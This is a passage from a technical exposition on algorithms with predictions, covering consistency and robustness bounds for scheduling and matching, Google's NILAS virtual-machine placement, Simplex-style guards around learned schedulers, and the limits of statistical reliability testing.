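The consistency is therefore at most 1.5 and the robustness at most 3. In general, the bounds are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ, so trusting the prediction more means choosing a smaller λ and accepting a weaker worst-case guarantee. The company improves on the classical ratio of 2 when its prediction is right, but its ratio can be as high as 3 when the prediction is badly wrong.

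### Scheduling jobs of unknown length

The same trade-off appears in scheduling. A single processor has a batch of jobs, all available at the start. It can pause a job and resume it later without losing time, but a job's length is unknown until it ends. The aim is to minimise the sum of the completion times. If the lengths were known, the best order would be shortest first, because a long job at the front delays everything behind it. With 99 jobs of one minute and one job of 1,000 minutes, shortest first gives a total of 6,049 minutes. Running the long job first gives 104,950, more than 17 times as much.

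Round-robin gives every unfinished job an equal share of the processor, so it doesn't need to know the jobs' lengths. In this batch, all the short jobs finish at 100 minutes, and the total is 10,999 minutes, or 1.8 times the optimum.

The ratio of round-robin's total completion time to the optimum never exceeds 2. For any two jobs, the optimal schedule runs the shorter one first, which delays the longer one by the shorter one's length. Round-robin runs them side by side until the shorter one finishes, so each delays the other by that length. This doubles the total delay between jobs, while the time the jobs themselves need stays the same. For n equal jobs the ratio is 2 − 2/(n + 1), which approaches 2 as n grows. No method without predictions can guarantee a fixed limit below 2 for batches of every size.

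Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar mixed round-robin with a rule that runs the job with the shortest predicted length. That job gets a fraction λ of the processor, and all the unfinished jobs share the rest equally. The ratio is at most

min{ (1/λ) · (1 + 2η/n), 2/(1 − λ) },

where η is the sum of the errors in the predicted lengths, in units no longer than the shortest job. Each half of the formula comes from running one method at reduced speed. Following the predictions alone has a ratio of at most 1 + 2η/n, and at a fraction λ of full speed everything takes up to 1/λ times as long. Round-robin's ratio of 2 becomes 2/(1 − λ) for the same reason. Work that one method does on a job can only help the other, so both limits hold at once.

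If the predictions put the jobs in the right order, a sharper analysis lowers the guaranteed ratio to (1 + λ)/(2λ). With λ = 1/2, the mix has a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 4. Plain round-robin guarantees a ratio of 2, so this setting lowers the guaranteed ratio by a quarter if the predicted order is right and doubles it if the predictions are useless.

The method did better than its proven limit of 4 in a simulation with 50 jobs of very uneven length. Following the predictions alone soon gave poor results as the errors grew, while the mix, with λ = 1/2, did no worse than round-robin even when the errors were very large. But the simulated errors were random noise added to the true lengths, and the proven limit also covers the worst possible predictions.

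### The best possible trade-off

For years nobody knew how much the 2018 mix could be improved. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, found the best possible trade-off for two jobs and a lower bound for larger batches, but the bound was far below what any algorithm achieved. When set to come within 1 per cent of the optimum with correct predictions, the 2018 mix had a robustness of 102, while Wei and Zhang's bound ruled out only values below about 7.

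Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, an October preprint, closed the gap for deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices. For any robustness R above 2, the best possible consistency is

c(R) = R · (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2))).

If R is 3, then (R + 2)/R² is 5/9 and the exponent is 3/5. Since (4/9)^0.6 is about 0.615, c(3) is 3 × 0.385, or about 1.16, the same value as in the preprint. If R is 10, c(10) is 10 × (1 − 0.88^(5/6)), or about 1.01. Benomar and Perchet also derive an approximation for consistency close to 1, in which a consistency of 1 + ε requires a robustness of about 1/√ε + 1/6. For a consistency of 1.0105, the unrounded value of c(10), the approximation gives a robustness of 9.9, close to the 10 used in the formula.

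The next table compares the curve with the 2018 mix and with the best algorithm before the 2026 work, which Benomar and other colleagues published in 2025. Each entry is the consistency that goes with the robustness on the left:

| Robustness | 2018 mix | 2025 algorithm | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

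At a robustness of 3, the 2018 mix guarantees no more than round-robin does, even with perfect predictions, whereas the best possible algorithm comes within 16 per cent of the optimum.

The algorithm does this by hedging only when it has to. At every moment, it compares its objective value so far with the lowest value that would have been possible if every unfinished job ended right then. It gives the next job in the predicted order as much of the processor as it can while keeping its own value within R times that minimum.

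With ten new jobs and R = 3, the total completion time grows by ten minutes every minute while all ten are unfinished. If the algorithm ran only the first job, the lowest possible total would grow by one minute every minute, and three times that is less than ten. Spreading some work over the other jobs raises the lowest possible total, because jobs that have all run for a while would have delayed one another under any schedule. The algorithm therefore gives the first job 53 per cent of the processor and splits the rest among the other nine. Once only three jobs remain, it can run the next one alone. With R = 10 it can do that from the start. The 2018 mix keeps spreading work at the same rate until the end, whether or not the bound still requires it.

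Every deterministic algorithm with robustness R must follow this rule. If it breaks the rule at some moment, an adversary can end every unfinished job an instant later. The algorithm could not have foreseen this, and its objective value already exceeds R times the optimum. It must therefore hedge in this way even when every prediction turns out to be right, which makes perfect consistency impossible. Predicted lengths are no more useful here than a predicted order.

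The preprint is new, and other researchers have had little time to check its proofs. Li, Christianson and Li independently reached a lower limit that matches the same curve for large batches, which is one reason for confidence. Randomised algorithms with predicted lengths can do better. Benomar and Perchet propose one with a robustness of 3 and a consistency of about 1.09, both averaged over the algorithm's random choices. Nobody yet knows the best possible curve for randomised algorithms.

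Smoothness matters as much as either number, because real predictions are never exactly right. The algorithm of Li and his co-authors has good consistency and good robustness, but it goes back to round-robin at the first error. If the model predicts 60 minutes for a job that takes 60 minutes and one second, the benefit is gone. (Its designers also offer a mechanism that tolerates small errors, which Benomar and Perchet say weakens it in practice.)

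Benomar and Perchet compared the methods on simulated batches of 100 jobs, with each method set to a robustness of 3. With accurate predictions, their own algorithm came within 3 to 9 per cent of the optimum. Li et al.'s algorithm, without the tolerance mechanism, was 19 per cent above the optimum with exact predictions and behaved like round-robin once there was any noise. When the errors became very large and a few jobs were much longer than the rest, Benomar and Perchet's algorithm did worse than the 2018 mix, although it stayed below its limit of 3. They have not shown that their algorithm is smooth in the formal sense, and list this as an open question.

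### Problems with a higher price

On a single processor, achieving a consistency of 1.1 means accepting a robustness of about 3.6, which many engineers would do. In other problems, the same consistency can require a much worse robustness. *The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (Ali, 2026) studies a problem in which requests arrive one at a time and each must be permanently assigned to a free server, with the goal of minimizing the distance between them.

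Imagine two drivers at opposite ends of a road one kilometre long, each of whom can take only one customer. A customer appears 50 metres from the first driver, but the prediction is to send the second. If the dispatcher ignores the prediction and the next customer appears where the first driver started, the drivers travel 1,050 metres in all. Following the prediction would have taken 950 metres, which is the optimum. Because 1,050 is more than 10 per cent above that, an algorithm with a consistency of 1.1 has to send the second driver. If the next customer then appears where the second driver started, the first driver has to travel the whole kilometre. The total is 1,950 metres, when the optimum was 50.

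More servers let an adversary repeat the trick over growing distances. With k servers and a consistency of 1 + ε, the robustness of a deterministic algorithm is at least

1 + 4/ε + 8/ε² + … + 2^k/ε^(k−1).

| Servers | Best ratio without predictions | Robustness at consistency 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | at least 41 |
| 3 | 5 | at least 841 |
| 4 | 7 | at least 16,841 |

A proven ratio of 841 is formally a guarantee, but it is too large to reassure a dispatcher. Requiring near-perfect consistency makes the ratio this large. For servers along a line, Ali notes that an earlier method has a consistency of 9 and a robustness that grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers. Whether a consistency of 9 is worth having depends on how far the classical method falls short on real requests.

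Some problems allow no trade-off between consistency and robustness, but some scheduling problems do. In *A Consistency–Robustness Framework for Robust Optimization*, Alghouass, Balkanski and colleagues (2026) studied schedules that must be fixed in advance, when each job's length is known only to fall within a range and a prediction gives one likely case. Consistency is the ratio of the schedule's finishing time in the predicted case to the best possible time for that case. Robustness is the ratio of its worst finishing time to that of the most cautious schedule. On identical machines, and on machines that differ only in speed, planners can achieve a consistency of 1 + 1/λ and a robustness of 1 + λ. For example, setting λ to 10 gives a consistency of 1.1 and a robustness of 11.

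That stops being true once each job can have its own length on each machine. One job and two machines are enough to show why. The job is predicted to take one minute on machine A but could take 10,000, and it always takes 100 on machine B. Picking A risks taking 100 times as long as B would, while picking B takes 100 times as long as necessary if the prediction is right. Replacing 100 with 1,000 and 10,000 with a million makes both ratios 1,000, so no fixed pair of bounds, one for right predictions and one for wrong ones, can cover every case. Alghouass and colleagues also show that on machines of different speeds the trade-off disappears if the planner knows only a limit on how many jobs may run long, even if that limit is one.

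The smoothness result is more encouraging. If every job's true length is within a factor η of its predicted length, a schedule with consistency α is at most η²α times the optimum for the true lengths. Errors of up to 10 per cent therefore raise the guaranteed ratio by at most 21 per cent.

A third 2026 result concerns a seller who wants to keep the classical guarantee in full. The seller receives offers one at a time, knows how likely each buyer is to offer any given amount, and must accept or refuse each offer on the spot. Suppose the first buyer always offers £1, and the second offers £100 with 1 per cent probability and otherwise nothing. The seller will average £1 whichever offer they choose to take, while a prophet who foresaw both offers would average £1.99. In general, the seller can guarantee half of the prophet's average, but no more.

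Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, give the seller a prediction of the highest offer that may be too low but never too high. They prove that a seller who keeps the classical guarantee of half the prophet's expected value when the prediction is uninformative cannot guarantee more than three quarters when it is perfect. A seller who knew in advance that the prediction was perfect could match the prophet, so the quarter is lost because the seller doesn't know how good the prediction is. If the prediction can also be too high by any amount, the shares guaranteed under uninformative and perfect predictions add up to at most one, so a seller who keeps the classical half gains no better guarantee from the prediction.

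### Virtual machines that outlive their predictions

Google uses a method related to these in Borg, the scheduler for which AlphaEvolve found a ranking formula. A cloud customer rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical host with others. Google wants some hosts to be empty because very large virtual machines need a whole host and updates are easier to install on an empty one (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024, *LAVA*). One long-lived virtual machine can keep a host occupied for months, so the scheduler tries to group virtual machines that will shut down at about the same time on the same host.

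Predictions made once, when a machine starts, cause trouble even if they are nearly always right. Suppose each machine that a model labels short-lived has a 1 per cent chance of being long-lived. If a host receives 70 such machines, the chance that at least one will stay for months is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50 per cent.

Google's method, NILAS (Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling), therefore keeps revising its predictions. In one example from Ling and colleagues, a machine's expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days, because most machines of its kind soon stop. If it is still running after one day, the expected remaining time is four days, and after a week it is ten. NILAS uses these revised figures each time Borg places a new machine:

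1. Borg lists the hosts that have enough room and satisfy every hard constraint.
2. It ranks them by its other goals, such as spreading tasks so that one failure does not stop them all.
3. Where hosts tie, NILAS predicts afresh when the last machine on each host will leave. It prefers the hosts whose emptying the new machine would delay least.
4. If hosts are still tied, Borg's usual packing rule decides.

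A host's only virtual machine may still be running a day after it was predicted to stop. A scheduler that relies on the first prediction treats the host as about to become empty, so it keeps long-lived machines off it. NILAS updates the prediction to account for the machine still running. If it now predicts another four days, the host is a good place for a new machine expected to last three.

In tests in live data centres, Google applied NILAS to half the hosts in each of three groups, and the share of empty hosts rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. Rolling it out to all machines of one type raised the share by about 4 points. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports that NILAS has been in production since early 2024 and that a one-point rise in empty hosts is typically equivalent to 1 per cent of a cluster's capacity. Because the tests were controlled, these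 results are good evidence that lifetime predictions help, although they all come from Google.

The evidence for revising the predictions is weaker. In simulations of 24 groups of hosts, NILAS increased empty hosts by 6.1 points over the existing scheduler, while a rival method that used the same model but predicted only once increased them by 5.0 points. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on revising the predictions.

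Ling and colleagues state a theorem comparing a packing algorithm that predicts once with the same algorithm when it corrects its predictions. If the first predictions have a constant error, the uncorrected version needs more hosts, and the excess grows in proportion to the size of the cluster. The theorem is not a robustness bound, because it doesn't limit how many hosts NILAS uses compared with the best possible packing. Google's protection comes from the model's position in the ranking. Like AlphaEvolve's formula, the model only ranks hosts that have room, and its predictions can't override Borg's higher-priority goals.

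They can still pack machines badly. Ling and colleagues describe how a machine that runs longer than predicted makes its host look suitable for more long-lived machines. Some of those also run longer than predicted, and the host may never become empty. Their more ambitious algorithm, LAVA, is designed to prevent this by filling gaps with machines expected to last no more than a tenth as long as the host's current machines. In the same simulations, LAVA gained 6.5 points, slightly more than NILAS.

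### What a robustness bound leaves open

A bound on total completion time does not protect any single job. Suppose a batch has 99 one-hour jobs and a one-minute job that has to finish within ten minutes, and the model wrongly predicts that the short job will take two hours. The 2018 mix with λ = 1/2 gives that job one hundredth of half the processor, so it takes about 200 minutes to finish. The total completion time is still within four times the optimum, as the proof guarantees, but the job misses its deadline by more than three hours. An engineer who needs to meet the deadline has to enforce it separately, for example by reserving processor time for that job.

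Hard constraints are easiest to keep when the algorithm can always refuse work. *A Switching Framework for Online Interval Scheduling with Predictions* (Antoniadis, Shahheidar and colleagues, 2025) studies bookings for a machine that serves one customer at a time. Each request has a fixed start and end, and the algorithm must accept or refuse it immediately. It refuses anything that overlaps an accepted booking, so the constraint holds whatever the predictions are. The proven bound is on the total hours booked, so the algorithm may still turn away an important customer.

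The proofs also depend on their models of the machine. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar assume that pausing a job takes no time, whereas a real processor loses some time at each switch. They add that no algorithm can offer a useful guarantee if the scheduler cannot pause jobs. The curve that Benomar and Perchet found therefore doesn't help a system that has to run each job to the end.

For most problems, no one has worked out such a curve yet. *Near-Optimal Consistency-Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (2026) lists a few problems with known trade-offs, including ski rental and currency conversion, and reports that the exact trade-offs remain open for many others. The scheduling problem above is among the simplest in the field, with one processor and every job present at the start, yet it took eight years to get from the first mix to the exact curve. Borg places machines that need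 processors, memory and storage at the same time and that arrive and leave without warning. Engineers can put a prediction into such a scheduler today, as Google did, but without a proof they have to judge it by tests.

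## Running a learned component behind a guard

Engineers can put a guard around the learned component to enforce a deadline that a robustness bound does not protect. They prove only that the guard enforces the requirement, whatever the component proposes. Borg's check that a machine has enough room is a simple guard, but deadlines and shared capacity need more elaborate ones.

### The Simplex architecture

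The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha had complicated software of all kinds in mind, including software that nobody could verify. The design suits learned components because it assumes nothing about how the complicated part works.

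Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have verified. They can use the fast program safely as follows:

1. Verified code carries out every move that the fast program requests. It lets the program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter an item.
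2. A timer starts, set to the time that the fast program is supposed to need.
3. If the program finishes in time, verified code reads through the list once to check that it is in order.
4. If the check fails or the timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list.

Step 1 matters because a program that returned a million zeros would pass the check on order. With all four steps in place, the output is correct for any fast program at all. The total time is at most the timer's setting, plus one pass through the list, plus bubble sort's own worst case. Bubble sort's worst case is quadratic, so Sha suggests replacing it with a faster verified routine, and Lammich's verified introsort could now do the job. (Introsort is itself an early fallback design, with a depth limit instead of a timer.)

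Engineers can check a sorted list before anyone uses it. An aircraft's controller is harder to guard, because its commands take effect at once and there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is correct. Simplex checks something easier, which is whether the aircraft could still recover afterwards:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
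3. If a simple, trusted controller could keep the aircraft stable from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the trusted controller takes over.

The monitor must switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent a failure. Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 metres a second and its trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the vehicle covers another 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch as soon as it detects an obstacle less than 50 metres ahead. If it switches at 35 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle even though the trusted controller brakes as designed.

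Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

### Catching a late job in advance

A small scheduling problem shows how such a test works. One processor has four jobs waiting and cannot pause a job once it has started. Job A takes up to 2 milliseconds and must end by 6 milliseconds. Job B takes up to 3 milliseconds and must end by 9 milliseconds. Jobs C and D are ordinary requests without hard deadlines and take 3 and 5 milliseconds. A learned scheduler proposes the order C, D, A, B. A would end at 10 milliseconds and B at 13, each 4 milliseconds late.

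The guard checks each choice before the processor starts the job. Let t be the current time, x the longest time the proposed job can take, and W(d) the total work left in the other hard jobs due by time d. The guard allows the proposed job only if

t + x + W(d) ≤ d for every hard deadline d still to be met.

The guard allows job C at time 0, because 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 is within A's deadline and 0 + 3 + 5 = 8 is within B's. At 3 milliseconds the scheduler proposes D. The guard rejects it, because 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 is past A's deadline of 6. The guard has to act before D starts, rather than wait for A to miss its deadline, because D would hold the processor until 8 milliseconds.

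Guards handle bad proposals in different ways. One design checks the whole plan at the start and, if the plan fails, switches to a fallback, here "earliest deadline first", which runs the hard jobs in order of deadline before anything else. Another, called shielding, filters out forbidden choices one at a time and lets the learned scheduler pick from the rest. A guard can also reserve capacity in advance, here the time from 4 to 9 milliseconds, and let the learned scheduler use the rest.

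| | A ends (due at 6) | B ends (due at 9) | C ends | D ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned order, no guard | 10 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| Switch to the fallback | 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Filter each choice | 5 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Reserve 4 to 9 ms | 6 | 9 | 3 | 14 |

All three guards meet both deadlines. Filtering keeps the most of the learned order in this case, because C still ends at 3 milliseconds and D is no later than under the fallback. The reservation is almost as good, but it leaves the processor idle for a millisecond because D is too long to fit before A.

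### Switching to a certified schedule

Robots and self-driving vehicles run several neural networks at once on accelerators, chips built for that kind of computation. Some results have hard deadlines, while others can safely be late. In an October 2026 conference paper, *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues used a learned scheduler for six accelerators, with a certified schedule as a fallback. They tested it only in simulation.

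Before the system starts, a conventional method builds a reference schedule. It contains only the hard jobs, and it meets every deadline even if each step of each job takes its longest possible time. Every 5 milliseconds the learned scheduler then proposes a plan that mixes hard and ordinary work. The guard compares this plan with the reference schedule up to a cut, a point just after the planning period when no hard step is in progress. It accepts the plan only if four conditions hold:

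- Each hard step runs on a suitable accelerator, has that accelerator to itself and starts after the steps it depends on.
- Any final step of a hard job that the plan completes before the cut meets the job's deadline.
- The plan completes every hard step that the reference schedule would have completed by the cut.
- Every completed step ends early enough for the next step of its job to start at the time the reference schedule gives.

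If all four hold, the system can return to the reference schedule at the cut and still meet every hard deadline. The same is true after a period spent on the reference schedule, so the guarantee carries over from each period to the next.

The guard does not check whether some other schedule could also meet the deadlines, because that would take too long. Adding up the work is not enough to tell. In 10 milliseconds, two accelerators provide 20 milliseconds of computing time, but they cannot finish three 6-millisecond jobs. Those jobs total only 18 milliseconds, but one accelerator would have to run two of them, which takes 12. With many jobs, no known method answers the question quickly in every case. The four conditions are quick to check, but they reject some safe plans.

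When the guard rejects a plan, the system discards all the ordinary work in it and follows the reference schedule for that period. If a hard job finishes early, the accelerator stays idle until the job's reserved time is over.

With the guard on, no hard job missed its deadline in the simulations, and under heavy load the scheduler finished 81.4 per cent of ordinary requests on time. With the guard off, it finished the same share of ordinary requests on time but met only 99.8 per cent of hard deadlines. At that rate, a job that runs every 10 milliseconds would be late about once every five seconds. Blanco and colleagues describe the fallback rate as very low and attribute this to training that heavily penalised missed hard deadlines.

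The learned part was also worth having. The best conventional scheduler with a deadline guarantee finished 50.7 per cent of the ordinary requests on time, and some clients got no timely answers. But the guarantee holds only if no step runs longer than its assumed maximum. The simulations took these maximums from profiling, which can miss the longest possible running time.

### Filtering out forbidden choices

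The test in the four-job example counted only the hard jobs that were already waiting. Suppose another hard job arrives at 3 milliseconds, after C has finished, and needs 2 milliseconds of processing by time 9. The hard jobs now need 7 milliseconds, but only 6 are left, so at least one must be late. If the processor had run A and B first, all three hard jobs would have fitted, so the guard was wrong to allow C.

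*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by treating scheduling as a game. The scheduler chooses which job runs next, and its opponent chooses when new jobs arrive and how long they take, within known limits. Before the system starts, a program works out every situation from which the scheduler can meet all the hard deadlines whatever the opponent does. The filter then allows any choice that stays within those situations, so it is as permissive as a safe filter can be.

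Because the number of situations can be enormous, the researchers use a simpler filter for large systems. It is based on earliest deadline first and allows ordinary jobs only when no hard job is waiting. This filter needs no calculation in advance, but it would have delayed C in the example for no benefit. The researchers also tried very high penalties instead of a filter, but a scheduler trained by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, still missed hard deadlines after long training.

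A filter can also slow down learning. In another of their examples, a hard job takes 2 units of time and arrives every 4 units, while an ordinary job takes 1 or 2 and arrives every 3. Both are due 2 units after they arrive. Only one ordinary job in four is certain to have enough free time to finish, so the scheduler has to learn how long ordinary jobs take from that quarter. Some of the shorter ones also finish at other times, but counting them would make the scheduler underestimate how long the jobs usually take.

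Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, a September preprint, apply a filter to cloud computing. Their system places 200 services on machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A language model wrote the placement program in advance, much as AlphaEvolve's models do, and the finished program runs behind these rules:

1. A machine may receive a service only if it has room for the service's reservation, which is set at the 99th percentile of its past demand.
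2. Premium services never run on spot machines, spare capacity that a provider sells cheaply and can take back at short notice.
3. At most 5 per cent of the services may move in any five-minute step.
4. A service must stay where it is for at least six steps before it moves, and for six more after a move.
5. The guard discards or corrects any proposal that breaks a rule. If the placement program crashes, the guard treats that as no proposal.

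The proof is short because the guard applies the rules outside the program. The guard removes spot machines from the list for premium services before the program scores anything, so the program cannot choose them. The first rule covers only the moment of placement, so demand can still outgrow the reservation later.

In simulations with real prices and recorded demand, Ding and Wang made spot machines disappear more often than usual and ran the system with and without its guard. A violation here means that a service is down or on an overloaded machine:

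| Rate of spot interruptions | Cost with guard | Premium violations with guard | Cost without guard | Premium violations without guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

In the first two rows, the unguarded system cost far less and worked about as well, so someone choosing by measured performance would have removed the guard at that point. At ten times the normal rate, the unguarded system collapsed. Premium services sat on machines that kept disappearing, and the program, with no limit on moves, constantly shuffled services. Ding and Wang removed all the rules together, so their test cannot separate the effect of the ban on spot machines from that of the limits on moving.

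They also tested the guarded program, which had trained on two days of demand from one source, on other days and on two other sources. It had the best combined score for cost and violations in all three tests. Its six rivals ran behind the same guard, so its lead came from the program itself. When they simulated an outage at Microsoft's cloud, premium services were in violation 0.25 per cent of the time under the program, compared with 0.37 per cent under a simple rule that looked for the lowest risk-adjusted price. Across all services the simple rule did better, at 0.34 per cent compared with the program's 0.41 per cent.

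### Reserving capacity

A company that runs a large language model for many customers may use a learned program to decide which requests to accept. If the program underestimates delays, it accepts too many, and customers who paid for guaranteed service wait with everyone else. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, preprint, July 2026) reserves capacity for B requests a second from these customers. Its guard accepts the first B of their requests in each one-second window, whatever the learned program proposes, and runs them ahead of any others in the queue.

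Acceptance is guaranteed by construction, provided that the guard knows who sent each request and agrees with the customer on when each window starts. The guarantee on delay needs an assumption about service time. If no request takes longer than s to serve, and the server handles C requests at once, a reserved request finishes within

s · (1 + B/C), with B/C rounded up to a whole number.

The 1 allows for an ordinary request that is already running, which the guard cannot interrupt. The reserved requests then run in groups of C. The formula also requires that the server can keep up with B requests a second and that reserved requests do not pile up from one window to the next. Tsai assumes the last condition without proving it.

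The test server had two V100 graphics processors and handled four requests at once. Tsai took 0.66 seconds as the longest service time. With four requests reserved each second, the limit is 1.32 seconds. His main experiment reserved six, which raises the limit to 1.98 seconds. This is longer than the 1.82-second deadline, so the formula does not guarantee that requests finish on time. The experiment measured no late requests among the 2,880 reserved in 40 runs, compared with 86 to 94 per cent late without the guard. The 0.66 seconds is also an observed maximum, not a proven one.

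Reserved requests can still be late if the server lacks the capacity to handle them. When Tsai reserved eight requests a second, the load rose to 19 per cent above what the server could handle, and 69 per cent of the reserved requests were late. In another test, he cut the server's throughput by 62 per cent without changing the reservation, and only 3 of 120 requests finished on time. Reserving a number of requests also works badly when their sizes vary. A few very long requests within the reserved number can occupy all four places, and in one test they made 39 to 51 per cent of the short ones late.

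An ordinary limit on each class of customer protected the reserved requests as well as Tsai's guard did, but a single limit shared by all traffic failed to protect 75 per cent of them. The benefit came from keeping separate capacity for customers with a guarantee, which network engineers have done for decades.

### What a guard needs

A guard can enforce only conditions that it can check in time, such as a deadline for a single job. Tsai points out that a guard cannot enforce a promise that 95 per cent of requests will finish within a second, because no single late request breaks the promise, so the guard has no definite moment to act.

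The fallback must also be able to handle the load. The reference schedule for the accelerators can, but only because it drops all the ordinary work. HELIOS kept its premium services running at ten times the normal interruption rate by paying for full-price machines, which other customers would also want in a real shortage. A company can also lose its fallback by giving up machines that the learned component doesn't need. If a learned scheduler fits a workload onto 80 machines and the trusted one needs 100, the trusted scheduler can't take over once the company gives up the 20 spare machines.

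A guard protects only the condition it states. One candidate program for HELIOS kept moving services off lightly loaded machines, and services were in violation 61 per cent of the time even with the guard on. The limit of 10 moves in each five-minute step still allows 2,880 moves a day. In one of Tsai's runs, every reserved request was on time but about 98 per cent of the ordinary ones were late. A scheduler that never runs ordinary jobs would pass the filter of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues. In their two-job example, its average penalty is two thirds higher than that of the best safe schedule.

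The guard has to work too. Sha says to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the guard or the trusted component, that the trusted component always runs in time, and that it keeps working despite every fault the designers have allowed for. Mistakes here are easy to make. An early version of the HELIOS simulator did not count services that were still on their way to a machine, so several could move into the same space at once. Ding and Wang fixed the error and repeated their experiments, and the ranking of the candidate programs did not change.

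Finally, the system should not fall back too often. Frequent switching can do harm, which is why HELIOS makes services stay where they are for a while. Even harmless switches reduce the time saved. In the earlier example, LearnedSort saves 0.7 seconds on a one-second sort. If a guard stops it after 0.5 seconds and starts std::sort, a failed run takes 1.5 seconds, a loss of 0.5. By the break-even formula, the guarded version saves time on average if it falls back for fewer than 0.7/1.2, or about 58 per cent, of lists. Without the guard, the limit for the worst failure was one list in 7,000.

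## How much a test result can establish

A short test can justify using the guarded sort, because it saves time even with frequent fallbacks. The unguarded version is worth using only if its failure rate stays below a much lower break-even point, and a good average speed does not show that it does. Whether a measured gain justifies giving up a guarantee therefore depends partly on how low a failure rate the test can demonstrate.

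### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose an algorithm fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and testers run it on n inputs drawn independently from its workload. The chance that every run succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If none of the n runs fails, the testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate p that would have made this outcome less than 5 per cent likely. The upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

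| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (LearnedSort's break-even threshold if a failure adds 100 seconds) | about 430 |
| 1 in 7,000 (the same threshold if a failure adds 5,000 seconds) | 21,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a failure rate of 0.7 per cent then takes about 680 runs. An algorithm that fails on 0.35 per cent of inputs, half the threshold, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 430 runs without a failure. Testers who want to recognise good algorithms as well as reject bad ones therefore need a larger sample than the table suggests.

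Even three billion runs may be practical for a fast routine, since one that sorts a short list in a microsecond finishes them in 50 minutes. But when each trial is a day in a data centre, as in the break-even example for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, 430 trials take 14 months.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some software has to meet much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

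Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which six bug fixes cut one program's failure rate per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They found that testers could check a system to this standard if it receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can simulate more than a million years of use in about 16 months. A program that plans a data centre's work once a night might qualify, if testers can also judge each answer quickly. Flight-control software processes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than running it normally.

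Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. An even chance of lasting a billion more hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had strong reasons to trust the program.

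Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in the record of similar programs, in careful development methods and in proofs. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified. The machine-checked sorting routines of Lammich and of Beckert and colleagues now look like good candidates, at least for assurance that the output is correct.

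The safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. A data-centre scheduler rarely needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If its owners can tolerate one failure in 7,000 runs, 21,000 suitable trials could be enough to show that it meets that target, but suitable trials are hard to get.

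### A month of data from one cluster

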